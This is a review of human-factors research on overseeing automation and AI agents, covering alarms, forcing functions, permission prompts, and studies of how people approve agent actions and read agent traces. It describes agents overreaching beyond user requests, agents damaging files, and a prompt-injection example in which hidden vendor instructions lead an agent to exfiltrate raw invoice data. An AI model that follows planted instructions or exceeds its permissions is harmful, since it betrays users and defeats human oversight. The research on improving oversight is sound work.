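*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a quality-control experiment in which the better of two yes-or-no alarms had a d′ of 2.6. Half the products were faulty, and 90% of its alarms were correct. If an alarm of the same quality screened 1,000 agent runs, of which 10 contained a real problem, it would raise about 105 alarms, and only nine would be real. If the designer added a stricter limit that half of the real problems exceeded, about ten alarms would turn red, half of them real. The other 95 would stay amber, with four real problems among them. The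 reviewer could then check the red alarms first, although the alarm would be no better at distinguishing runs with real problems from those without.

Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz tested graded alarms in *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (1988). Participants performed a tracking task while judging whether sets of numbers contained a signal, and an automated aid used colour or synthetic speech to show how likely a signal was. The alarms helped people divide their attention between the tasks and did not necessarily add to their load. Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey (2014) compared graded alarms with yes-or-no alarms in a similar pair of tasks. People with graded alarms trusted them more, responded to them more often and did better at both tasks. When participants could also check the raw data, only those with yes-or-no alarms did worse at the other task.

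In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, however, student pilots got no benefit from having three alert levels instead of two. Grading alarms also requires an assumption about how common problems are. In the example above, if one run in 1,000 contained a real problem instead of ten, about a tenth of red alarms would be real instead of half. Reviewers might also learn to ignore all amber alarms, and so miss nearly half of the problems the alarm detects.

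Grading alarms does not reduce their number either. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* notes that designers in many fields accept excessive false alarms because they fear the consequences of a missed event. Small fluctuations and messages unrelated to safety add to the total.

### Displays that show how values constrain one another

Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente developed ecological interface design for people who run complex systems such as power plants. *Design and Evaluation of Ecological Interface of Driving Warning System* and *Exploring Effects of Information Filtering With a VR Interface for Multi-Robot Supervision* describe two steps in the method. The designer first analyses the system to decide what information operators need, then chooses a way to present it that lets them use it with as little reasoning as the task allows.

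A conventional display for a water tank, for example, shows inflow, outflow and water level as three numbers. An ecological display might draw inflow and outflow as two bars joined by a line, whose slope shows whether the level should be rising or falling. If the line indicates a rise while the level falls, the tank is probably leaking. An operator can see this without doing the arithmetic, even if the designer did not anticipate that leak.

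*Integrated System Design* lists favourable controlled experiments in process control, neonatal intensive care, network management, aviation and military command, but a list of successes does not show how large the benefit usually is. In a nuclear plant experiment that the robot-supervision paper cites, operators made fewer errors, reacted faster and had a lower mental workload. In another study, drivers judged situations more accurately and confidently, and understood them faster from a short glance. These gains are mostly in understanding, which planted cases and graded alarms do not directly address.

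*Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* reports an early anaesthesia test with the opposite result. Everyone in the control group identified a simulated blood loss, but three people with the new ecological display did not. Eight participants stopped using the conventional monitor when the new display was available. The designers then interviewed anaesthetists and rearranged the display around the information that participants had used most. An integrated display can evidently draw attention away from the raw values without giving people everything they need.

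The benefit can also depend on how people use the display. Klaus Christoffersen, Christopher Hunter and Vicente (1998) had a small group control a simulated heating process over six months. The ecological display led to deeper knowledge and better control only among people who actively reflected on what it showed. The others who used it learned little and performed poorly, though no worse than people with a conventional display.

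The design also requires good instruments and a system whose workings designers can describe. Dal Vernon Reising and Penelope Sanderson (2004) found that having too few sensors could make it harder for operators to diagnose faults with such a display. Physical laws link the values in a water tank. Some values in an agent's task are also linked, such as a total price that must equal the sum of its parts, but most of what an agent does has no such constraints.

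### Handing the task back at intervals

Another remedy is to switch the automation off now and then, so that people look at the instruments again and keep up their skills.

Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996). The tasks were much the same as in Parasuraman's earlier experiments, and the computer again watched the gauges. One group took over the gauges for the middle ten minutes of the second of three half-hour sessions. In a second group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took over. Everyone else left the gauges to the computer throughout.

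All groups detected few automation failures at first. The two groups that were given ten minutes of manual control caught significantly more failures after the automation resumed, and the gain lasted for the rest of the experiment. Because the experiment lasted 90 minutes, it cannot show how often someone who uses automation every day would need a period of manual control. The change of activity may also account for part of the gain, since an interruption could also restore detection in Mackworth's clock test.

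Results from another kind of task are less favourable. David Kaber and Mica Endsley (2004) varied the degree of automation and the length of the manual and automatic periods in a simulated control task. The degree of automation had more influence on performance in the main task, while the schedule mainly affected perceived workload and performance on a secondary task. The timing of a manual period therefore matters, because the added work may come when the person is already busy.

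Someone who makes every tenth hotel booking by hand loses a tenth of the time the agent would save. But they would keep reading cancellation conditions and might notice more quickly when the agent ignored one. Many reviewers cannot do the agent's work at all, such as users who ask an agent to write software because they can't program.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People who receive AI advice are tempted to skip their own judgement. Hospitals use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt quick conclusions, and researchers have adapted such routines, known as cognitive forcing functions, for use with AI. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such routines on 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate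 and replaced it with one that had less carbohydrate but a similar flavour.

A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the pictures. In one forcing design, participants answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In the other two, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion or click a button to see it. The comparison designs showed the suggestion at once with an explanation. The results for choosing the ingredient to remove were:

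| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct across all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing raised correct choices by 0.66 standard deviations, a fairly large effect. This made up for less than half of the accuracy people had lost by seeing the AI's wrong answers. Accuracy across all pictures did not improve, so participants must have rejected more of the AI's correct suggestions. The averages imply that when the AI was right, participants chose correctly about 72% of the time without forcing and about 67% with it.

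If rejecting wrong advice counts as a hit and rejecting right advice as a false alarm, a rough calculation from the published averages shows d′ rising from about 0.2 to 0.5 with forcing. Forcing therefore seems to have made people both more sceptical and slightly better at telling good advice from bad. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not particularly support making people commit to an answer over making them wait.

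Buçinca and colleagues also warned that the most effective designs were the least popular, a finding that later papers often repeat. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. Their trust in the AI and their wish to use the system were only slightly lower, and neither difference was significant. The main evidence for the warning is a correlation: people who liked and trusted a system more did worse when it was wrong. This could be partly because trusting people follow advice.

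The evidence that forcing mainly helps people high in need for cognition (the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking) also depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, people high in the trait improved from 2% to 11% correct on the complete decision, which included finding the best replacement. The others went from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change. On the simpler choice of which ingredient to remove, both groups improved by similar amounts (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites other studies that found differences between these groups without any forcing.

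Later tests have had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 participants did writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, some participants had to identify hidden assumptions in the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some did both. The assumptions question reduced overreliance most and did not increase mental load. Combining the two questions brought no clear advantage and may have done harm. But participants found the what-if question more helpful, so a company that relied on user feedback to choose a design would probably pick the less effective one.

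*AI Watchdog* (2026), a preregistered experiment with 150 people, found no clear benefit from requiring people to reply to warnings in writing. A scripted AI tried to manipulate participants as they planned a trip and a work presentation, while a separate program monitored the conversation. Some participants received warnings during the conversation, and some of them had to write a reply. Others received advice beforehand, and a control group received neither.

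The simple warning reduced the share of the AI's recommendations that people followed from 72% to 54%. With the written reply, the share was 63%, not significantly different from the control group or the simple warning. Half of the control group chose a more expensive, lower-rated hotel, compared with 13% of the people with the simple warning. However, 80% of participants across all groups flagged none of the manipulation, and the warnings did not change this significantly.

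The experiment had only 30 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of forcing. Participants also had no real money at stake. Because every decision followed an attempt at manipulation, the experiment could not test whether warned people would also reject good recommendations more often.

The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) rates the influence of cognitive forcing as positive, but its summary table cites only one study for that rating. Papers also disagree about partial explanations, which withhold some of the AI's reasoning so that people have to work it out themselves. Ghosh and colleagues cite work on partial explanations as showing a way to reduce overreliance, whereas *AI Watchdog* cites the same work as evidence that they reduce it less than full explanations do. Cognitive forcing can probably help with some tasks, but neither the size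 of the effect nor the best form of forcing is settled.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

An alternative to forcing, which makes it harder to accept an answer without thinking, is to make the thinking easier. If people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the likely benefit, an explanation should reduce overreliance only when it makes checking easier than doing the task alone. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this prediction in five studies with a total of 731 online participants in the United States.

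Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path passed through a wall, so participants could check an answer by following the path. In a large maze, this is much easier than searching for the way out.

In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes but reduced overreliance in large ones. The estimated difference was 1.74, with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 2.76. This figure is probably in log-odds, which would mean the odds of accepting a wrong answer were between five and six times as high without the path. In an exploratory analysis, people with the path also chose the correct exit more often overall in large mazes, so they had become better at telling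 right answers from wrong ones and were not simply rejecting more answers.

The form of the explanation also mattered. When the researchers wrote the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people relied on wrong answers as much as they did with no explanation. When the highlighted path changed colour after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. The group was tiny, but the result fits the general pattern. Raising the payment for a correct answer from one cent to 50 cents per maze also reduced overreliance, which supports the idea that people respond to the stakes.

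The researchers expected the benefit in large mazes to depend on need for cognition, but found no such interaction. If this result holds up, it would be an advantage over forcing, since low-effort checks might help people who dislike effort as much as people who enjoy it. However, an exploratory analysis did suggest a difference in the medium mazes, and the study did not directly compare the two approaches.

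Every wrong answer in the maze came with a visible error, which is often not true of real explanations. An AI's written reasons for a diagnosis may sound convincing whether or not the diagnosis is correct. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Explanations that highlighted the parts of the image the AI had used did not significantly reduce this loss. Clinicians still had to make the diagnosis themselves to know whether the AI was right.

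More recent reviews are also cautious. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* notes that researchers have often found that explanations increase overreliance. Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026), in *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, argue that some interventions backfire because they make an AI seem better suited to the task than it is. These findings are compatible with the maze results if checking most explanations takes nearly as much effort as doing the task. For the Lisbon booking, a general statement that the hotel met the user's requirements would be quick to read but useless for checking the booking. A link to the exact line about cancellation would let the user compare it with the request in seconds.

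In both the meal and maze experiments, the AI was wrong in at least a fifth of cases, so the results, like those from simulators, may not apply to systems that rarely fail.

| Intervention | Behaviour changed | Strength of evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted test cases | Looking: people find more targets of the planted kind | Good in the laboratory for simple searches; indirect at airports | Time spent on fictional cases; little help with other kinds of problem |
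| Likelihood alarms | Looking: people divide attention better between alarms and other work | Moderate, with at least one null result | Needs a realistic base rate; people may ignore the lower levels |
| Ecological displays | Understanding, and often speed and accuracy | Broad but uneven, with an adverse result in anaesthesia | Expensive analysis, good sensors and user training |
| Periodic manual control | Looking: people detect more automation failures afterwards | Limited to short simulator studies, with mixed results | Lost time and extra workload; requires someone who can do the task |
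| Cognitive forcing | Action: people follow fewer wrong suggestions | Mixed; positive in 2021, with both positive and null results in 2026 | Delay, complexity and more rejection of correct advice |
| Explanations that are easy to check | Understanding and action: people reject more wrong answers | Good for mazes; weak or negative for many real explanations | Errors must be visible in the explanation, which is often impossible |

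## Experiments on approving an AI agent's actions

An approval prompt appears automatically, but reviewers still have to read it, understand it and refuse the action if it is wrong. Phones and web browsers showed people similar prompts long before AI agents did, and researchers have measured how people respond to them.

### Permission screens on phones

In 2011, someone installing an Android app saw a final page listing what the app would be able to do, such as read contacts or send text messages. They could accept the whole list or cancel the installation. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users and interviewed another 25 in person.

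The interviewers asked people to install a coupon app on their own phones and did not mention security. Of 24 people, four (17%) looked at the permissions, ten didn't look but knew the page listed them, and ten had never noticed the list. In the survey, which had different participants, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions during their last installation. The two percentages are almost the same, though the interview group was tiny.

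Few survey respondents understood the list. Each answered three questions about what a permission allowed, and only eight of 302 got all three right. The scoring was strict. Only 21% of answers were completely correct, but 53% included at least one correct choice. A common mistake was to read the large category heading and skip the smaller line below it. The permission to make phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and nearly as many people thought it let the app charge their credit card as knew it let the app place calls.

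People also struggled to work out what an app could not do. Only nine of the 25 interviewees could tell whether an app they used could send text messages, which is no better than guessing. To rule it out, they would have had to know that sending texts required a separate permission, one of more than 100. Someone who lets an agent fill in a passenger form has the same difficulty, because they can't tell from the request whether they are also allowing it to search a folder of scanned documents.

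The interviews covered looking, understanding and acting in the same 25 people, so there is no need to multiply figures from separate studies. Five of the 25 could describe abandoning an installation because of permissions. Two of those five could explain few or none of the permissions on their own phones, so people sometimes act on a warning they don't understand. Only two of the 25 (8%) had looked at permissions, understood them and acted on them.

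Felt and colleagues recommended that permission screens describe risks instead of resources, for example "use your data plan" in place of "full Internet access". They did not test the new wording, but designers of prompts for AI agents have since adopted a similar idea.

### Browser warnings

People pay more attention to some browser warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings shown to Firefox and Chrome users who had agreed to share their data. The study measured how often people clicked through a warning to the site.

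| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site distributes malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site imitates another to steal passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser cannot verify the secure connection | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Warnings of the first two kinds were almost always right. The third kind often appears because a harmless site's security is badly configured, and people may have learned that they can usually ignore it. They also clicked through the most common connection error more quickly and more often than a rarer one (82% against 57%). This fits the laboratory finding that people stop responding to alarms that are often false.

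Chrome and Firefox had different click-through rates on connection warnings, possibly in part because Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Suppose someone turns back at the warning for one site and proceeds to another site nine times. Firefox would record one click-through in two warnings, or 50%, and Chrome would record nine in ten, or 90%, for the same behavior. An agent that remembers approvals would likewise produce a lower approval rate than one that asks every time.

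Of the people who clicked through a connection warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds. Chrome users opened the longer explanation for only 1.6% of connection warnings. Extra clicks did not seem to deter people much, since about 85% of the Firefox users who reached the last confirmation went ahead. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision when they see the warning and then make whatever clicks are needed to carry it out.

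Technically skilled users were not clearly more likely to heed the browser warnings. People using Linux or test versions of the browsers, who are probably more technical than average, clicked through several of the warnings more often than other users.

### Habituation

Three of the ten interviewees who knew about the Android permissions but didn't look at them said they had stopped looking. Psychologists call this weakening response to a repeated message habituation.

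Anthony Vance, Bonnie Anderson and Jeff Jenkins measured brain activity and eye movements during a five-day laboratory experiment and found that attention to security warnings fell over the week, with some recovery between days. They also ran a field experiment, described in Campus Technology's *Research* (2018), in which participants installed and evaluated three apps a day for 15 days. Each app triggered a warning that listed its permissions, some of them alarming, such as permission to sell the user's browsing data.

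Small changes in a warning's appearance made people heed it "20 percent more of the time", according to *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018). That could mean a relative increase of 20 percent or an increase of 20 percentage points. These changes may also make people refuse more harmless requests.

Other designs are meant to draw attention to the important part of the message. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested some that only highlighted the key text and others that briefly blocked the risky choice. In one experiment, participants answered the same pop-up repeatedly until a line of its text changed, and the researchers recorded who noticed. Because every participant had seen many repetitions by then, the experiment could compare designs among habituated people but could not measure how much habituation had reduced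 their chance of noticing the change, as Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues acknowledge in *Revisiting Pop-Up Fatigue and Approaches to Prevent It*.

Better design can also make people obey a warning without helping them understand it. Malkin and Egelman (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, questioned more than 6,000 browser users about warnings they had just seen. By then, redesigns had made people heed warnings more often, but earlier research suggested that many still didn't understand them. Obedience is enough for a malware warning, because leaving the site is nearly always right. It doesn't help much with an agent's prompts, because the right answer is usually to allow the action and occasionally to refuse it.

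### What agents' prompts show, and how many there are

Most approval prompts in current agent products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review by Peiran Wang, Ying Li and Yuan Tian. Some give no context and only ask whether to allow "this action". Products sometimes preview changes to a file or show a plan of the whole task, but they seldom show anything comparable for a command.

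*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 31 of them, a prompt had shown the user a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. In 80 reports, the user had switched prompts off, often because a session would otherwise have involved hundreds of them. The reports cannot be used to estimate how often prompts fail, because people report damage but not the prompts that prevented it.

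Asking a reviewer to approve fewer actions might make oversight safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Emre Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request. In an invented example, an agent performs 500 actions a day, and a monitor ranks them by risk. The 20 riskiest include 70% of the harmful actions, and a reviewer who sees only those 20 catches 80% of the harmful ones among them. The reviewer then stops 0.70 × 0.80 = 56% of all harmful actions. If the reviewer sees all 500, no harmful action goes unreviewed, but a tired reviewer might catch only 40% of them.

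With these numbers, asking about everything is worse whenever fatigue lowers the reviewer's hit rate below 56%. The argument therefore depends on how quickly reviewers tire. Turan models this but doesn't test any reviewers.

### Approving each action or setting rules in advance

People could also set an agent's permissions once, before it starts, instead of answering every prompt. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. Unlike most participants in studies of agent approval, they resemble ordinary users of a travel-booking agent.

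Participants supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day that included a trip to the airport. It attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and seven were overreach. Every participant saw the same plain-language descriptions, including the amount, the recipient or the data involved. The three groups made their decisions in different ways:

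- With per-action approval (34 people), participants allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- With automated review (44 people), an AI model had sorted the actions beforehand. It let eight necessary ones run and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.
- With standing rules (35 people), participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, which were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

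| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions, including rule setting | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Standing rules may have taken less time than per-action approval, but the estimate was too uncertain to establish a difference.

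The rules blocked so little because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 participants each faced seven cases of overreach, or 245 in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 produced prompts, and participants approved 133 of them, which accounted for most of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

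An "ask" rule would have done little harm if people had answered the prompts as the other groups did. But they approved more of every kind of overreach:

| Overreach action | Approved under per-action approval | Approved under automated review | Approved when standing rules led to a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
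| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The comparison is not quite fair, because the strictest people with standing rules had chosen "never" and saw no prompt. But this can't explain the whole gap, since even if everyone who saw no prompt had refused, the group would still have approved 133 of 245 cases, or 54%, against 40% with per-action approval. Yan could not determine what caused the rest of the gap. Perhaps people felt they had already set their limits and treated the prompt as a formality, but they were not asked.

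Assignment to groups was also not fully random, because Yan added 19 people to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended. The added participants did not create the result, since standing rules still blocked 25 points less overreach than per-action approval in the original random sample. But that sample had only 16 people with standing rules.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. The study counts any action the task did not call for as overreach, but users are free to accept an extra they like. Most people in every group approved the call to the airport, which seems a reasonable offer. Excluding that call, the approval rate for overreach was 32% with per-action approval and 61% with standing rules, so the gap does not depend on it. Before the task, participants had also said what they would want in similar situations. People in the standing-rules group later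 saw prompts for 56 overreach actions of a kind they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24.

For most categories, choosing "never" would also have blocked necessary actions, such as paying for the ride. In the private information category, both actions were overreach, so "never" would not have blocked anything necessary. Still, 23 of 35 people chose "ask" and only ten chose "never". Choosing "ask" made sense because they could not know in advance which actions would come up. They also reported feeling highly in control, as did people in the other two groups.

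The automated-review group was a small test of whether fewer prompts make people more careful. Its members saw ten prompts instead of 18, and seven of those ten concerned overreach, but they blocked no more of it than people who were asked to approve every action. The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, which may be too short for anyone to tire, but the result does suggest that people approve overreach for reasons other than fatigue.

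Yan proposes that an agent could learn from a user's repeated answers. If a user keeps approving messages to the same person, the agent could suggest a rule that allows them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If so, the rule would permanently give the agent more freedom than the user intended.

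### When the problem lies in an earlier step

In Yan's experiment, a careful reader could recognise overreach from the prompt and the assigned task. In other cases the prompt contains no sign of trouble. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give an example with invoices:

1. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and to send the external auditor summary totals only.
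2. The agent reads a note from a vendor in which an attacker has hidden instructions.
3. The agent follows the instructions and copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv.
4. The agent asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name is unremarkable. The request is wrong only because of the file's contents, which the agent added at step 3.

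Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, each reviewed 12 such requests, half of them unsafe. The paper doesn't describe their technical backgrounds. Each person used one of four interfaces, with 20 people per interface. The plain prompt gave a short description of the action. The second interface added the exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient, which still look harmless in the invoice case. The third added the user's original instruction and a complete chronological log, which in the invoice case includes an entry showing that the agent selected raw rows.

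The fourth display, called a consent ledger, showed the same facts as the log but organised them around the action's consequence. It quoted the user's restriction at the top. Just above the decision buttons, it stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass it to the auditor. It also highlighted the supporting log entries, which the reviewer could open. It did not state that the request broke the restriction, so the reviewer had to work that out by comparing "raw invoice rows" with "summary totals only".

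| | Plain prompt | Exact arguments | Chronological log | Consent ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Harmless requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension questions correct | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median decision time | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the evidence. Showing them the log instead of the plain prompt cut unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points but more than doubled the time per decision. Someone who answers 100 prompts a day would spend about 64 minutes on them with the log and 27 with the plain prompt.

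The further gain from reorganising the same facts is uncertain. After adjustment, people with the ledger approved 7.9 points fewer unsafe requests than people with the log. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, which is compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or a slight harm. The analysis was also exploratory, because the researchers had not registered it in advance. There is somewhat better evidence that people decided faster with the ledger, by about five seconds.

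People also refused more harmless requests as the interfaces became richer, so some of the drop in unsafe approvals may have come from reviewers being more suspicious in general. Counting refusals of unsafe requests as hits and refusals of harmless ones as false alarms, the published rates give a d′ (a measure of how well reviewers told the two apart) of about 1.3 for the plain prompt, 1.6 for the log and 1.8 for the ledger. Reviewers therefore seem to have become better at telling the requests apart as well as more willing to refuse. At the log's false alarm rate, reviewers with the plain prompt's d′ would have refused about 54% of unsafe requests, but those using the log refused 67.5%. These estimates are rough because the false alarm rates are based on 10 to 17 refusals per interface.

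People were no better with the ledger than with the log at catching violations that depended on a connection across several steps, approving seven of 30 such requests with each. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a chain that runs through several files. Thirty decisions per interface are too few to establish whether the ledger helps with these violations, which are the ones reviewers most need help catching.

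Participants in the experiment also saw only ledger statements that were true and complete. In practice, software has to work out these statements by tracking where each file's contents came from. The researchers' monitor records what the agent does, not what it reports, and treats a new file as derived from everything the agent read to make it. In a separate test without participants, the monitor caught 107 of 120 violations and raised false alerts on five of 120 harmless cases. A reviewer who trusts the ledger would probably approve most of the violations the monitor misses.

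The same monitor can block actions without human approval. When it did, one test agent carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 attacks, compared with 52 when the monitor was off, though it completed fewer harmless tasks (100 of 120, down from 104). If the monitor works this well, it makes sense to let it block clear violations and send people only the cases where it lacks evidence, as the paper proposes. But this performance requires a complete record. When parts of the record were missing, blocking every uncertain action cut the completion rate for harmless tasks to 77%.

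### Simulated stakes and frequent problems

Participants in both experiments saw bad requests far more often than most users would. Half of the requests in the ledger study were unsafe, and 39% of the actions in Yan's study were overreach. Participants responded by refusing many requests. With the plain prompt in one study and per-action approval in the other, they approved about 73% of all requests, whereas Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent Claude Code approve 93%.

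Suppose only one request in 100 is unsafe and reviewers with the ledger behave as they did in the study. In 10,000 requests, they would stop 76 of the 100 unsafe ones and also refuse about 1,400 harmless ones. Few people would keep using an agent if it meant refusing that many harmless requests. Reviewers would more likely become more willing to approve, much as people searching for rare targets become more willing to report finding nothing, and would let more unsafe requests through.

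The lack of real stakes probably has the opposite effect. Nobody in Yan's experiment paid for the lounge pass or had their messages read. Studies of browser warnings suggest how much this matters. In one that Akhawe and Felt review, 57 people saw a security warning while logging in to a bank, and 53% clicked through it. Among those who used their own passwords instead of fake ones, the figure was 36%. In another, 80% of participants clicked through a Firefox connection warning much like the one a third of users clicked through at home. More than 40% of those participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. *Improving Computer Security Dialogs* likewise states that people take more risks in a laboratory than in daily life.

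So real losses should make people approve less, while rare harmful actions and repeated decisions should make them approve more. Neither agent experiment varied any of these factors, so the results don't establish which has the strongest influence. Comparisons between interfaces in the same experiment are more reliable than the absolute rates, but they could also change under these conditions. For example, a log that takes 39 seconds to read might help a reviewer over 12 decisions, but the reviewer might have stopped reading it by the hundredth.

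Participants in both experiments also only judged requests, whereas the 303 people in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used agents to finish a job, such as choosing the best candidate for a post. They did not know that the study was about security. Attackers had compromised the agents, for example through a note hidden in a CV. Only 8.6% of participants noticed any deception, although 75% had felt confident that they could recognise the risks of AI. Technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios, which the researchers attribute to experts trusting the agent's process and focusing less on its content.

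The figure is not directly comparable with refusal rates, because these participants were not asked to judge a request and had to notice a problem themselves. Li and colleagues found that warnings worked best when they interrupted the task and were quick to verify. Other warnings often increased trust in the agent, apparently because participants took them as a sign of openness.

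## Experiments on reading the record of what an agent did

After an agent finishes a task, a reviewer who doubts the result has to read the trace, the record of what the agent did. This takes longer than answering permission requests during the task, and the reviewer has to decide what to look for. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how well people do this, mostly with small groups of technically experienced participants.

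### Three studies of a web-browsing agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, a research agent that browses websites, runs code and handles files. The agent lists its plan, each action and a summary of each group of actions next to a view of the browser, and users can open screenshots from the matching entries. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents.

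In the first study, participants had the agent do three tasks at the same time: add a pizza to an online order, collect every tuna appetiser from a recipe site, and calculate how much a family of four would save at the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. Participants could change the plan, take over the browser or start again, so the results reflect the person and the agent together. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the pizza order went wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipe list in five of ten and the aquarium calculation in ten of twelve.

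The most common error in the aquarium task was estimating the youth price, which the agent did in six attempts when it could not find the real one. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The aquarium also has separate prices for residents of Washington State, and the agent treated the family as non-residents. Two participants realised this, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment.

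The pizza order failed for a different reason. The participant believed a log entry that said the agent had added three items, but the browser showed only two. The participant could have caught the error only by comparing the entry with the cart, not by reading the log more closely.

Many participants looked at the final answer first and opened the trace only if something seemed wrong. One saw that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back to after missing something. Participants accepted some errors knowingly. One noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and considered that good enough.

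The second study compared three shorter presentations that the researchers made by hand. One was a flowchart of the agent's actions. Another was a written justification with links to screenshots as citations. The third was a checklist of the requirements the answer had to meet, followed by the assumptions the agent had made, for example that a museum visitor would not bring guests. The full trace was available next to each presentation. Participants judged nine finished tasks, three per presentation, and two of every three tasks had wrong answers.

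| | Flowchart | Citations | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Correct answers accepted | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per task | 6.5 min | 6.5 min | 8.7 min |

Participants did best with the checklist but also took longest. The checklist's lead is uncertain because the numbers are small (the first row represents 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23) and each design had its own tasks, so the checklist's tasks may have been easier. For some tasks, the researchers also counted "insufficient information" as a correct answer. With the checklist, participants accepted all 12 of the correct answers they saw, so they did not reach the higher hit rate by rejecting everything.

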